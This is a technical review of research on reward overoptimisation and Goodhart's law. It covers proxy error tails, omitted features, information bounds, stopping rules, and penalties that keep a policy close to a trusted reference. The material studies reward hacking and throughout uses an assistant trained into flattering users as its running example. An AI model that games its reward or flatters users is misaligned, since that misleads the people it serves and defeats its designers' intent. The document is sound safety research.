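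El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulate a recommendation algorithm whose user comes to prefer whatever the algorithm has already shown. The proxy underestimates this effect. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, proxy and goal have a correlation of 0.8. The best version has a true score of 56,539, but the version with the highest proxy score has a true score of only 986. The scoring formula contributes to this result because it gives enormous credit for recommendations that almost exactly match the user's current preference, which by itself produces extreme values. They call the simulation suggestive but not compelling evidence.

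The shape of the tail of a real reward model's error has to be measured, which is hard because the errors that matter are too rare to appear in an ordinary test sample. Majka and El-Mhamdi call for studies of which tasks produce heavy tails. If the error has a heavy tail, a penalty on KL divergence may not prevent the harm, as a later section explains. A reward of 1 for passing a set of tests and 0 for failing can't have a heavy-tailed error, provided the true value is also bounded. Under very strong optimisation of this reward, every program passes, and the true value depends on which of the passing programs training finds.

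*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that the strong case is plausibly the default for general-purpose AI and that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. It concludes that developers need a principled limit on optimisation. The tail results show only what follows if errors have a certain shape, so they don't establish that the strong case is the default. The claim about the breaking point is better supported, because a designer can't tell case one of the running example from case two by the ratings alone. She might still find a safe stopping point if she knew something about the distance between the proxy and the true reward.

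### Features the proxy leaves out

When a reward leaves something out, its error depends systematically on the goal. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies this in a model where the state of the world has L attributes. A person's utility increases with every attribute, but the proxy includes fewer than L of them and increases with each one it includes. A robot gradually changes the world to raise the proxy as far as possible.

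The attributes all use a limited resource, such as money, time or space on a screen, so lowering one makes room to raise another. A robot that maximises a proxy reward based on only some of the attributes can therefore always gain by taking resources from the others. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if this process settles at some state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum there.

Their example is a system that recommends content. It has four attributes: advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is their sum, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each, and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a utility of 16. The proxy is revenue plus engagement. As the system shifts resources towards these two, utility first rises, because they started too low, and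 reaches its maximum of 20 when all four attributes are 5. Utility then falls to 14.1, when revenue and engagement are about 7.1 each and the other two are zero.

The loss in this example is small, because pushing an attribute below zero would use up resources instead of freeing them. For utility to become arbitrarily low, the model needs further conditions:

- The robot must eventually reach the proxy's highest possible value, or raise it without limit if it has no maximum.
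- Lowering an omitted attribute must always free some of the resource, however low the attribute already is.
- The states that are both feasible and at least as good as any given utility level must form a compact set. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or bad.
- At least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough.

The proof starts with an arbitrary utility level u. Compactness guarantees that, among the feasible states with utility of at least u, some state has the highest proxy value. In that state, the robot can slightly lower an attribute the proxy omits and use the freed resource to raise one it includes. The proxy is then higher than in any feasible state with utility of at least u, so a robot that keeps raising the proxy must end up with utility below u.

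An invented example with two attributes, a and b, shows how much the last two conditions matter. The proxy is a alone, and a + b can't exceed 0. Utility is −e^(−a) − e^(−b), so each attribute matters more the scarcer it is. The best state is a = b = 0, with a utility of −2. Maximising the proxy gives a utility of about −148 if b can fall to −5, and about −22,000 if it can fall to −10. "Arbitrarily low" therefore means that the loss is finite for any fixed floor on b but grows without limit as the floor drops. If utility is a + b instead, the robot can exchange one attribute for the other forever without harm, because neither becomes more valuable as it gets scarcer. The compactness condition then fails. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that diminishing returns are enough to satisfy it if utility and resource use are each a sum of separate terms for the attributes, and the extra resources needed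 per unit increase in an attribute never fall close to zero.

The result also requires the proxy to ignore an attribute completely. In the same example, suppose the proxy were −e^(−a) − 0.01e^(−b), which includes b but gives it a hundredth of its proper weight. Maximising it leads to a = 2.3 and b = −2.3, with a utility of −10.1. That is far worse than −2, but the loss is now bounded, however low b could fall. So including an attribute with a badly wrong weight can be much safer than omitting it, at least if the proxy penalises severe scarcity heavily. A learned reward model may give some weight to almost everything that raters notice, so the theorem applies more directly to what raters never see, such as an answer's effects on people outside the conversation.

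Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedies relax the same assumptions. If the robot could keep every omitted attribute constant, every gain in a suitable proxy would be a gain in utility, but the designer would need a way to protect attributes that she hasn't listed. Alternatively, the proxy could include the attributes that currently give the most utility per unit of the resource. For a robot that doesn't waste resources, a small enough increase in that proxy is sure to raise utility. To go further, the designer would have to change the proxy as circumstances change.

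### Too little information about what the designer wants

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) derives a limit from the amount of information in the proxy. Rewards in its model are what the paper calls consequentialist, meaning that they depend only on the outcome and not on how the agent brought it about. The outcome may be a complete record of everything that happens. The designer writes the proxy, and the agent then learns exactly how its environment works and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

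They compare this agent with two baselines. An uninformed policy, such as a neural network with random weights, is chosen without information about the environment or the true reward. V₀ is the expected true reward of the best uninformed policy. An uninformed reward, such as a reward model with random weights, is a proxy that contains no information about the true reward or the environment. An agent that maximises such a reward still knows how the environment works, so it pursues an arbitrary objective competently.

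Marklund and colleagues expect the second baseline to be far worse. In their example, a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained network falls over and lies there, but a superintelligent robot that maximises a random function of its camera images might rearrange the world into something unrecognisable. They set a threshold V† between the two baselines and call an expected true reward below it catastrophic. The theorem doesn't require anything dramatic to happen below the threshold. If the designer sets V† equal to V₀, any result worse than that of a useless but harmless agent counts as a catastrophe.

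The remaining ingredient is attainability. For an agent that knows the environment, each outcome has a highest probability with which the agent could bring it about. The attainability of the outcome is the average of this probability over the environments that the designer considers possible. Let p be the highest attainability of any outcome. Let q be the average true reward from maximising the best uninformed reward, plus half its standard deviation. If the agent's expected true reward is at least V†, the proxy must carry at least

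D(V†, q)/p

bits of information about the true reward, where D is the KL divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities v and q:

D(v, q) = v log₂(v/q) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − q))

Here, "information" means the mutual information between the proxy and the true reward. If the designer specifies the proxy in a message of fixed length, the message must be at least that many bits long.

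### Why the bound holds

A simple case illustrates the main idea. Suppose each outcome is safe, and worth 1, with probability q, and is otherwise worth 0. Each outcome is also attainable with probability 1/L, and all these chances are independent. This is equivalent to sorting the outcomes at random into L bins and drawing one bin at random to be the attainable set. The designer writes the proxy without knowing which bin will be drawn, and the agent then takes whichever outcome in that bin has the highest proxy reward.

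1. If the proxy carries no information about a bin, its favourite outcome there is safe with probability q.
2. To raise that probability to v, the proxy needs at least D(v, q) bits about the rewards in the bin.
3. The rewards in different bins are independent, so information about one bin is useless for the others, and the requirements add up.
4. The average of v over all the bins must be at least V†. Because D is convex, the total is lowest when every bin has the same v, and it is then L times D(V†, q).

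Setting p = 1/L gives the bound. In effect, the designer has to supply a long contingency plan, because most of the safe outcomes she could name will turn out to be unattainable.

### How many bits is that?

If the threshold is 0.5, the baseline q is 0.01 and the attainability is one in a million, then D is 2.33 bits and the proxy must carry at least about 2.3 million bits, or 290 kilobytes. A proxy that carries more could still be unsafe. This is a lot to get from human feedback alone, since a choice between two answers carries at most one bit and Gao and colleagues used only 100,000 labelled pairs. But developers pretrain reward models on far more text than this, and much of that text also carries information about what people value. The bound would reach a terabyte only if attainability were below one in three trillion.

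Marklund and colleagues give much larger numbers for a coding agent that maintains a company's software. They suggest that specifying a single outcome might take terabytes, and that the contingency plan might need millions or billions of outcomes. But by their own approximation, each outcome requires V† times the bits needed to pick out a safe one, which depends on how rare safe outcomes are, not on how many bits it takes to describe the outcome in full. If one outcome in a billion is safe, D is 14 bits, and a plan with a billion entries needs less than 2 gigabytes. For each entry to need a terabyte, the share of outcomes that are safe would have to be about 2 to the power of minus 16 trillion.

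Very low attainability is easier to justify. If the record of an outcome includes 42 coin tosses that neither the designer nor the agent controls, no exact record has an attainability above one in four trillion, and the bound exceeds a terabyte. But this argument depends on the theorem's assumption that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent. No real preferences fit that assumption, because two records that differ only in one irrelevant coin toss would have unrelated values and the designer would have to judge each separately.

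An extension of the theorem allows for some generalisation by grouping outcomes into known cells. Every outcome in a cell has the same reward, and rewards are independent across cells. The bound has the same form, but p is now the highest attainability of any cell. Marklund and colleagues argue that grouping is unlikely to help much, because similar outcomes should be about equally attainable. In the extreme case they analyse, the environment is deterministic and either every outcome in a cell is attainable or none is, so a cell is no easier to reach than a single outcome.

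The coin tosses are a counterexample to that assumption. Grouping all the records that differ only in the tosses into one cell removes the whole factor of four trillion. In any given environment only one version of each record can occur, but the agent reaches the cell whichever version it is. The bound stays large only if many uncertain details matter to the designer and combine without any pattern. If each detail added to or subtracted from the total value, as each room does for the cleaning robot, 42 numbers would describe all four trillion combinations.

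The bound also becomes trivial if a capable agent can reach some cell in almost every environment. One candidate is the set of outcomes in which the agent visibly did nothing, which should be about as good as V₀. If the agent could almost always reach it, p would be close to 1 and the bound would be a few bits. Rewarding the agent for a record of inactivity might still be unsafe in practice, because a very capable agent could fake the record, but that danger would not come from a shortage of bits.

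The theorem also assumes that the designer's preferences are independent of which outcomes the agent could bring about. This is doubtful too, because people mostly want things they have seen or can imagine achieving. These objections do not invalidate the theorem, but they weaken the claim that safe specification takes a prohibitive amount of information. Supporting that claim requires an estimate of how much structure human preferences have, and the independence assumptions rule out most of that structure. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that their treatment of generalisation is incomplete and leave a fuller one to future work.

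They also limit what the result implies for current systems. Developers usually stop training early and deploy a model with fixed weights, which isn't explicitly maximising a reward while people use it. They consider it an open question whether such a model might behave as if it were.

### A little optimisation of a crude proxy

Marklund and colleagues also prove a more encouraging result, which they call Goldilocks' law. The agent starts by choosing at random among the best uninformed policies. It then shifts probability towards policies with a high proxy value, as under a KL penalty of strength 1/λ, so a larger λ means more optimisation pressure. For any positive number of bits, some proxy carrying at most that many bits raises the agent's expected true reward above V₀ at some positive λ. The result requires that the sets of policies and outcomes are finite and that the starting policies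 sometimes differ in true value.

The proof concerns the first small step away from λ = 0, where the expected true reward changes at a rate equal to the covariance between proxy value and true value among the starting policies. Marklund and colleagues choose a proxy that equals a small multiple of the true reward plus independent noise. The noise averages out, so the expected covariance is positive and the first step increases the expected true reward. They can reduce the information in the proxy as far as they like by making the multiple small enough.

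This proves that some amount of optimisation is useful, but not how much. The gain may be tiny, and the proof covers only a proxy built for the purpose. If a proxy's covariance with the true value is negative, even a little optimisation does harm.

The running example shows why the right amount of optimisation is hard to find. If the three answers start out equally likely, the covariance is positive in both cases, so a little optimisation helps in both. The true value peaks at a λ of about 0.5 in case one and 0.35 in case two. The assistant never becomes worse than one that answers at random in case one, but it does in case two once λ exceeds about 1.6. A designer could use expert scores for a sample of the starting model's answers to decide whether to begin optimising. To decide when to stop, she would need to know how the true value changes further from the starting point.

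### Where the accounts agree and conflict

In all of these models, some optimisation of an imperfect proxy can be worthwhile even when unlimited optimisation is not. They differ in how bad the end result is. When the goal is bounded and the error is independent and heavy-tailed, the true value returns to the average it had before optimisation. In the model of missing features, it can fall far below the starting point, and in the information model it falls towards the value of pursuing an arbitrary objective.

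Part of the disagreement comes from whether the proxy's errors are random across policies or across outcomes. El-Mhamdi and Hoang consider selection among options, which could be policies. If a proxy's errors are independent across policies and completely dominate its scores, choosing the highest-scoring policy amounts to choosing one at random, which is usually harmless. Marklund and colleagues assume that the proxy lacks information about outcomes. Most random policies lead to a few ordinary outcomes, like the robot lying on the floor, but an agent that knows its environment can choose among all attainable outcomes. If it chooses on the basis of noise, it gets a random one, which may be terrible. Random errors in scoring policies are therefore less dangerous than random errors in scoring outcomes.

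In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the error is entirely systematic. The proxy overrates exactly the states where the omitted attributes are low, and the resource constraint makes these the states with the highest proxy values. The model resembles the cases in which the error depends on the goal, but it doesn't require a heavy tail.

The models also imply different improvements to the proxy. If the problem is a heavy tail, reducing the typical error only delays the fall, and the designer should look for the largest overestimates. If the problem is missing features, she should make sure the proxy gives at least some weight to everything that could become very bad. If the problem is missing information, she needs more feedback and a reward model that generalises from it correctly. These improvements are compatible, but higher average accuracy on a benchmark isn't enough to achieve any of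 them.

A proxy can also fail badly without meeting any of these conditions. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) explains the geometry of such a failure, using the kind of environment in which Marklund and colleagues showed the harm of confusing means with ends. An agent has to leave a waiting state worth 0, pass through an intermediate state worth −1 and reach a goal worth 20, after which it returns to the waiting state. Suppose leaving the waiting state takes 30 steps on average. A full round then takes 32 steps and earns 19, or 0.59 per step. Suppose also that the proxy is correct except that it values the intermediate state at 1. On the proxy, a full round earns 0.66 per step, but staying in the intermediate state for ever earns 1. An agent that maximises the proxy therefore stays there and earns a true reward of −1 per step, the worst possible result. Because the agent can never spend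 much time at the goal, the polytope of occupancy measures is nearly flat, and a slight change in the proxy's direction moves the best policy to a distant corner.

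## Stopping early and planning for the worst case

A designer who sees only the proxy return can't tell when the true return starts to fall. But she may know roughly how accurate the proxy is, and Karwowski and colleagues use that knowledge to decide when to stop training.

In this section, θ is an upper bound on the projected angle between the proxy and the true reward. The set of possible true rewards contains every reward within θ of the proxy. Multiplying a reward by a positive number doesn't change how it ranks policies, so we can give all these rewards the same length. After projection, they form a cone around the proxy.

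If the designer in case one of the running example knows the exact angle, 22.7 degrees, then case one lies on one edge of the set. The reward on the opposite edge gives flattery 3.58, accuracy 0.05 and silence −3.63. As far as she knows, accuracy may be worth three times as much as flattery, or almost nothing. A bound of 47.5 degrees would also bring case two into the set.

### When all the possible rewards agree

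Suppose training could move the policy from A to B. Let r₁ be the projected proxy and J₁ the proxy return. Theorem 1 of Karwowski and colleagues is that some reward in the set ranks A above B exactly when

(J₁(B) − J₁(A)) / |η_B − η_A| < sin θ · |r₁|

The left-hand side is the proxy gain per unit of distance between the two occupancy measures. If it is at least the threshold on the right, B scores at least as high as A under every possible true reward.

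To prove this, let φ be the angle between the move and r₁. The proxy gain is the dot product of the two, so the left-hand side equals |r₁| cos φ. The condition is therefore cos φ < sin θ, which means φ + θ is more than 90 degrees.

A reward ranks A above B when it makes an angle of more than 90 degrees with the move from A to B. Every reward in the set is within θ of the proxy r₁, and r₁ is at an angle φ to the move, so no reward in the set can make an angle larger than φ + θ with the move. If φ + θ is at most 90 degrees, no reward in the set ranks A above B. If it is larger, rotating r₁ directly away from the move by θ, or until it points exactly opposite the move if that happens first, gives a reward in the set that ranks A above B.

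Karwowski and colleagues state the theorem for angles up to 180 degrees, but it holds only up to 90. Beyond 90 degrees, the set of rewards keeps growing while sin θ shrinks. At 180 degrees the set contains every reward of the chosen length, so any move does worse under at least one of them, even though sin θ, and therefore the threshold, is zero.

### The stopping rule

The rule applies this test to each step of training and stops at the first policy from which the next step would gain less than sin θ · |r₁| per unit of distance. Every earlier step passed the test, so none lowered any possible true reward.

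Karwowski and colleagues' pseudocode has the inequality the wrong way round in both the 2023 version and the conference version. As printed, the loop continues while the gain is at or below the threshold, so it would stop at the safest steps and continue through the dangerous ones. Their Corollary 1 has the correct inequality.

In the running example, |r₁| is √38, or 6.16, and sin 22.7° is 0.386, so the threshold is 2.38.

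| | Distance | Gain in rating | Gain per unit | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Until silence runs out | 0.41 | 2.53 | 6.16 | Continue |
| From there to always flattering | 0.66 | 0.47 | 0.71 | Stop |

The assistant stops with flattery at 8/15 and accuracy at 7/15. Its true return there is 1.93, the highest on the path, and full maximisation would reduce it to 1. The second stretch would pass the test only if 6.16 sin θ were at most 0.71, so the ratings are safe to maximise fully only if the designer knows the angle is below about 6.6 degrees. For any bound between that and 90 degrees, the rule stops at the same place. It therefore also stops at the peak in case two, where the true return is 1.80, so the designer doesn't have to know which case she is in.

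In a post introducing the paper, Karwowski and colleagues call this the optimal stopping point because it is the last one at which they can prove that Goodharting hasn't happened. In Corollary 1 of the paper, they make the stronger claim that the rule picks the policy on the path with the highest worst-case true return over all the possible rewards, provided the gain per unit of distance never increases along the path. They give no separate proof, and the claim can fail after the path has turned more than once.

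For a counterexample, suppose there are four answers, rated 5, 0, −2 and −3, the assistant starts by choosing at random, and θ is 36 degrees. The proxy rises by 6.16, 5.10 and 3.54 per unit of distance on the three stretches of the path, and the threshold is 3.62. The rule therefore stops before the third stretch, where the best answer has probability 0.78. If every possible reward is scaled to the length of the proxy, the lowest gain from the start is 2.86 at the stopping point but 2.95 for an assistant that always gives the top-rated answer. Some possible rewards fall on the last stretch, but they had gained more than the others earlier, so their total gain is still at least 2.95.

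### Choosing among all policies

The second method isn't restricted to policies on the training path. It looks for the policy with the highest worst-case return among all of them. Measure a policy's position from the point where the projected returns are zero, which in the running example is the random policy. Split that position into a part p along the proxy's direction and a part of length q at right angles to it. For θ below 90 degrees, the lowest return over the set is

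|r₁| (p cos θ − q sin θ)

because the worst possible reward leans away from the sideways movement by the full angle θ. Dividing by cos θ gives the objective in Proposition 4 of Karwowski and colleagues, which is the proxy return minus a penalty of |r₁| tan θ for each unit of sideways movement. With θ = 0 there is no penalty and the method simply maximises the proxy. As θ approaches 90 degrees, the penalty rules out almost any sideways movement. The lowest of several linear functions is concave, so any local maximum of this objective is also a global one, and an optimiser can't get stuck at a poor policy.

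The two edges of the set are enough to find the worst case in the running example:

| True return | At the stopping point | Always flattering | Always accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case one | 1.93 | 1 | 3 |
| Opposite edge of the set | 1.93 | 3.58 | 0.05 |
| Lowest | 1.93 | 1 | 0.05 |

Whenever training starts at the zero point and the rule stops it at the first turn, stopping early and planning for the worst case give the same policy, because the policy at the stopping point has the highest worst-case return of all policies. The path is straight up to that turn, so the return has risen by the same amount under every reward on the edge of the set. Any further move lowers the return under at least one of those rewards, and that return becomes the new minimum.

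Adding a constant to a reward doesn't change how it ranks policies, but it can change which of the possible rewards counts as the worst, so it matters where zero is set. Proposition 4 uses the projected rewards, which put zero at the point nearest the origin in the space that contains the polytope. In a larger environment, this point need not be a policy that anyone uses. Measuring each reward's gain over a particular starting policy is easier to justify, though it can lead to a different choice.

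### What stopping early costs

Stopping early gives up true reward whenever the true return would have kept rising. Proposition 5 bounds this regret. If both rewards are scaled to length 1 and θ is now the exact angle between them, the regret is at most the diameter of the polytope minus the product of cos θ and the distance between the first and last policies. The bound holds because the true return can't vary by more than the diameter, and training has already gained that product.

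In case one the diameter is √2 and the bound is 1.41 − 0.41 × 0.92 = 1.04. The actual regret is 0.21. The gap between the best and worst policies is 1.37, so the bound allows a loss of three-quarters of that gap. The argument also works only while the path is straight, because after a turn the true return may gain less than cos θ per unit of distance, or fall. If the assistant in case two goes all the way to flattery, the formula gives a bound of 0.86, but the actual regret is 0.93.

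Karwowski and colleagues tested the stopping rule in the small random environments where they had measured how often Goodharting occurs. They replaced steepest ascent, which they considered infeasible to compute exactly, with the two entropy-like training methods from those experiments. The true return never fell before the stopping point. The theorem guarantees this if the angle is correct, so the result mainly confirms that the implementation works.

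The rule also gave up a lot of true reward. The table shows the percentage lost, with ranges where the two training methods differ.

| Environment | Average loss | Median loss | Largest gain in any run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with a cliff | 44 | 42–44 | 14 |
| Grid with a penalty-free path to the goal | 41 | 36–37 | 62 |
| Ordinary grid | 29–31 | 21–22 | 21 |
| Binary tree | 20–21 | 9–10 | 49 |
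| Random transitions | 10 | 0.1 | 43 |

In the environments with random transitions, at least half of the runs lost almost nothing, but a minority lost a lot. Closer proxies tended to lose less, because a smaller angle lowers the threshold and lets training continue longer.

Even in the runs where full maximisation would have caused a fall, the rule led to an average loss unless the fall was large. A line fitted to those runs alone shows an average loss of 39 per cent when the fall is close to zero. It shows no loss only when the fall reaches about a fifth of the range between the worst and best policies, and most falls were much smaller. The fit is loose, explaining 23 per cent of the variation. Even so, these experiments do not support using the rule to raise the average true return, and Karwowski and colleagues recommend it only where avoiding Goodharting is essential.

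### When the angle is wrong or unknown

If the true angle exceeds θ, the guarantee no longer holds and the rule may do no better than full maximisation. In case two, a designer who trusted a bound of 5 degrees would get a threshold of 0.54. Both stretches would pass, and the assistant would end up always flattering, with a true return of −1. A bound that is too large, up to 90 degrees, is safe but stops training earlier than necessary.

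Commenting on the post by Karwowski and colleagues, John Wentworth objected that Goodhart's law is about generalisation rather than approximation. In his example, a bounty on dead snakes works until people start farming snakes, and then the proxy isn't even roughly right. A co-author replied that the angle gives equal weight to all states and actions, so a proxy that is accurate only on familiar behaviour can still be at a large angle to the true reward. This answers the objection to the theorem, but it makes the angle harder to estimate, because the designer has to know how accurate the proxy is in situations nobody has seen.

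Another commenter guessed that the rule would stop "so early as to be useless". An agent that earns reward for moving right in a Mario game will at first fall into pits more often than one that presses buttons at random. If falling into pits could be the true goal, training would have to stop before the agent learned to jump. A reader replied that a bound on the angle excludes rewards so opposed to the proxy. That is true if the bound is tight enough, so the objection is strongest when the designer knows too little about the proxy to set a tight bound.

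The rule also requires the occupancy measure of each successive policy. Karwowski and colleagues suggest either estimating it from sampled trajectories, which takes a lot of computation and gives noisy results, or solving a system of linear equations that grows with the number of states and actions. Projecting the reward also takes a lot of computation in environments with many states.

The rule as stated would also stop almost all useful training of a language model. Suppose a prompt has a million possible answers, with ratings whose standard deviation is 1, so that |r₁| is 1,000. A pretrained model spreads its probability evenly over a thousand of them, and training moves it to the better half of that thousand. If the ratings are roughly normal, the average rating rises by 0.8 over a distance of 0.032, a gain of about 25 per unit. The rule would allow this ordinary improvement only if the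 designer knew the angle to within 1.4 degrees, because nearly all of the proxy's length comes from answers the model never gives. The problem is worse for real models, which have far more than a million possible answers.

### Stopping rules for language models

Stopping rules for language models therefore use other signals. The most direct is a second, more trustworthy score, calculated at intervals during training. In a training run in *Rubric Dropout* (2026), one language model produces the reward by grading answers against a list of criteria, and a stronger model from another family grades the same answers every 20 steps. The sign of reward hacking is a fall in the stronger judge's score while the training judge's score rises. A constant bias in either judge couldn't cause this divergence, but the stronger judge may still make errors that change as the answers change.

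*EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes ending a run after two consecutive falls in a held-out evaluation score and keeping the best saved version of the model. In the paper's tests, 98 per cent of the runs this rule stopped were overoptimising, and it stopped 1.5 per cent of the healthy runs. Stopping every run at a fixed point caught all the bad runs but also stopped 65 per cent of the healthy ones. Watching for the training loss to level off caught only 38 per cent of the bad runs.

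These figures come from a simulator, not real training. Zhang and colleagues programmed 60 per cent of the simulated RLHF runs to peak between 55 and 75 per cent of the way through and then decline, which is the pattern their rule looks for. In real training, an evaluation score that shared the reward model's errors could also keep rising while the true value fell. Saving earlier versions of the model is the more reliable part of the proposal, because if the designer can go back to the best one, stopping late wastes computing time but doesn't harm the final model.

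Some warning signs don't require a second score. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) train a reward model that compresses each answer into a short internal representation. They record where the original model's answers lie in that space and count a new answer as an outlier if its position would be very improbable for one of those answers, for instance below 1 per cent. They treat a rising share of outliers as a sign that reward hacking is getting worse, and developers can use this to decide when to stop. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a similar signal from the network's final layer.

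Such signals can detect unfamiliar answers but not familiar ones that the proxy overrates. In the running example, a third of the answers are flattering from the start, so an assistant that came to give only flattering answers would produce no outliers, however much harm those answers did.

For best-of-n sampling, the designer chooses n instead of a stopping time. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) gives an algorithm, HedgeTune, that finds the n at which the expected true reward peaks. It needs proxy and true scores for a sample of answers, but only once, and it doesn't need access to the model's probabilities. With enough expert scores, HedgeTune would distinguish the two cases of the running example, where the best n is three in case one and two in case two.

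No stopping rule helps if the true reward falls as soon as optimisation begins. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives exact results for two proxies in a small artificial problem. As optimisation of the first proxy gets stronger, the true reward rises from 0.31 to about 0.67 and then drops to 0.40. With the second proxy, the true reward falls from the start, so the best available policy is the one the designer already had.

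### Is pessimism the right attitude?

Both methods from Karwowski and colleagues protect against the worst reward in the set, however unlikely it is. The usual alternative is to give each possible reward a probability and maximise the expected true return. Because return is linear in the reward, this is the same as maximising return under the probability-weighted average of the possible rewards.

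If the designer thinks the proxy is equally likely to be wrong in every direction, that average points the same way as the proxy, and she should maximise the proxy fully. In the running example, suppose she gives equal probability to case one and to the reward on the opposite edge of the set. Always flattering has an expected true return of 2.29, compared with 1.93 at the stopping point and 1.53 for always answering accurately. If she gives case one a probability above 64 per cent, perhaps because raters are known to like flattery, always answering accurately becomes the best choice. The stopping point is not strictly better than both of the others at any probability. A designer who considers only expected return therefore never has a reason to hedge between flattery and accuracy, although she can have a reason to stop when training can only move along a fixed path.

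A designer might still prefer a certain 1.93 to an even chance of 1 or 3.58. Caution is easiest to justify when a bad outcome would be hard to reverse, or when she has no sensible way to assign the probabilities. Having many users doesn't make the gamble safer, because an error in the ratings affects all their conversations in the same way, so it doesn't average out.

The argument against planning for the worst case is that it may be very improbable, and guarding against it makes results worse in all the other cases. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) describes this problem for reward models that deliberately score uncertain answers low. If they are too pessimistic, they underrate good policies, and training then excludes those policies. The set of rewards within a given angle is an especially crude description of uncertainty, because it treats an error that favours flattery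 and an equally large error that favours accuracy as equally serious possibilities. Liu and colleagues apply worst-case optimisation to a different set, defined by correlation under a reference policy.

The large average losses in the experiments may not carry over to real systems, because the errors in those random proxies did not consistently favour bad behaviour. If raters consistently overrate flattery, restraint is more useful. But a designer who knows about that bias can do better by correcting the ratings than by stopping halfway between flattery and accuracy.

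She can tell from the stopping point which correction she needs. By the time the assistant stops in the running example, it no longer chooses silence, and the only open question is whether flattery or accuracy is worth more to the user. Karwowski and colleagues sketch an algorithm that obtains a more accurate proxy, with a smaller angle bound, whenever the test fails, and then continues. They prove that it reaches the best policy for the true reward, provided that the bounds shrink towards zero with successive proxies.

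Human feedback may not become arbitrarily accurate in this way. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) studies the nearest equivalent for language models, retraining the reward model on new feedback between rounds of optimisation. Another reward model provides the feedback in place of people. Overoptimisation decreased over successive rounds, but the improvement began to level off after three rounds and never removed the problem entirely. Restarting each round from the original language model was the most reliable variant, although it left less room for optimisation.

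## Keeping the policy close to a trusted one

The angle between two rewards gives equal weight to every possible behaviour, including behaviour that no policy in use would produce. A designer who has a policy she trusts, such as current practice or a pretrained model, can instead check the proxy on that policy's behaviour and then limit how far training moves the new policy from it.

### Reward hacking as doing worse than the reference

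In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) count a reward as a proxy only if its correlation r with the true reward is positive under a trusted reference policy. They define reward hacking as occurring when a policy optimised for the proxy has a lower true return than the reference policy.

The correlation requirement rules out rewards that nobody would choose as a proxy, such as the negative of the true reward, even though training on them makes the true return fall. The policy must also do worse than the reference policy to count as reward hacking, so a mediocre policy doesn't count if it still beats what the designer had before.

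A proxy reward is hackable if it and the true reward rank any two policies in opposite orders. Goodharting occurs when the true return rises and then falls during training. Under the new definition, reward hacking occurs when optimisation ends with a lower true return than the reference policy's. In the running example, the reference policy gives each answer with probability one third and has a true return of 0. Case one is hackable and shows Goodharting, since the true return rises to 1.93 and then falls to 1, but it isn't reward hacking because the final return is still above 0. Case two is also hackable and shows Goodharting, and it is reward hacking because the true return ends at −1.

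Whether a policy counts as reward hacking depends on the reference policy it is compared with. If the assistant in case one had started out answering accurately 90 per cent of the time and split the rest equally between flattery and silence, its true return would have been 2.55, and always flattering would be reward hacking. If the assistant in case two had started out silent 80 per cent of the time and split the rest equally between accurate answers and flattery, its true return would have been −2.8, and even the damaging flattery would count as an improvement.

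### A lower bound on the true return

To turn the definition into a training method, Laidlaw and colleagues need a measure of how far a policy has moved. Let μ be the policy's occupancy measure, scaled so that its entries add up to 1, and let μ₀ be the same for the reference policy. The chi-squared divergence between them is

χ² = Σ (μ − μ₀)² / μ₀

summed over all state-action pairs. Dividing by μ₀ makes a change expensive where the reference policy rarely goes. Always flattering has a chi-squared divergence of 2 from the reference that treats all three answers alike. If the reference flatters one time in a hundred, the divergence is 99.

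Let P be the gain in proxy return over the reference policy, and T the gain in true return, each measured in standard deviations of that reward under the reference policy. For any policy that never does anything the reference policy never does, Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

T ≥ (P − √((1 − r²) χ²)) / r

To prove the bound, we rescale both rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy, and subtract r times the true reward from the proxy. The remainder has mean 0 and variance 1 − r². When the policy moves from μ₀ to μ, its average changes by P − rT. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality (a dot product is never more than the product of the two lengths), that change is at most √(1 − r²) times √χ². Rearranging gives the bound.

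In case one, r is 0.92 and the bound guarantees that always flattering has a true return of at least 0.95. The actual return is 1, so the bound is nearly exact and correctly rules out reward hacking. In case two, r is 0.68 and the bound is −1.10, so the designer has no assurance and would be right to worry.

The designer can't maximise the true return, but she can maximise the bound. This amounts to maximising the proxy return minus λ√χ², where λ is √(1 − r²) times the proxy's standard deviation under the reference policy. The reference policy scores zero on the bound, so if training finds the maximum and the designer has the right r, the resulting policy can't be worse than the reference. In the running example, the resulting policy flatters 59 per cent of the time in case one and 55 per cent in case two, and otherwise answers accurately. Its true returns are 1.82 and 1.73 respectively.

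Avoiding harm is easier to guarantee than improvement. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for every correlation r between 0 and 1, there is an environment in which some policy beats the reference on both rewards, yet the bound never rises above zero. The method would then return the reference policy. The gain it can guarantee is also limited to √χ² times a factor that grows with r, from 0.27 at r = 0.5 to 0.63 at r = 0.9.

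### Why penalise occupancy?

RLHF usually penalises differences between the trained policy's action probabilities and the reference policy's in each state. Laidlaw and colleagues penalise differences in occupancy instead, because small changes in action can add up to large changes in which states the agent reaches. In their simulation of a diabetic patient, a policy that usually gives slightly less insulin than the reference looks almost identical to it at each step, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range.

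Small differences between policies at each step can add up to a large difference over many steps. Suppose the reference policy gives slightly too much or slightly too little insulin with equal probability at each step, and the trained policy gives too little 60 per cent of the time. The KL divergence between their action probabilities is only 0.02 per step, however many steps they take. But after 100 steps the trained policy's expected total dose is lower by two standard deviations of the reference policy's total, and after 10,000 steps it is lower by twenty.

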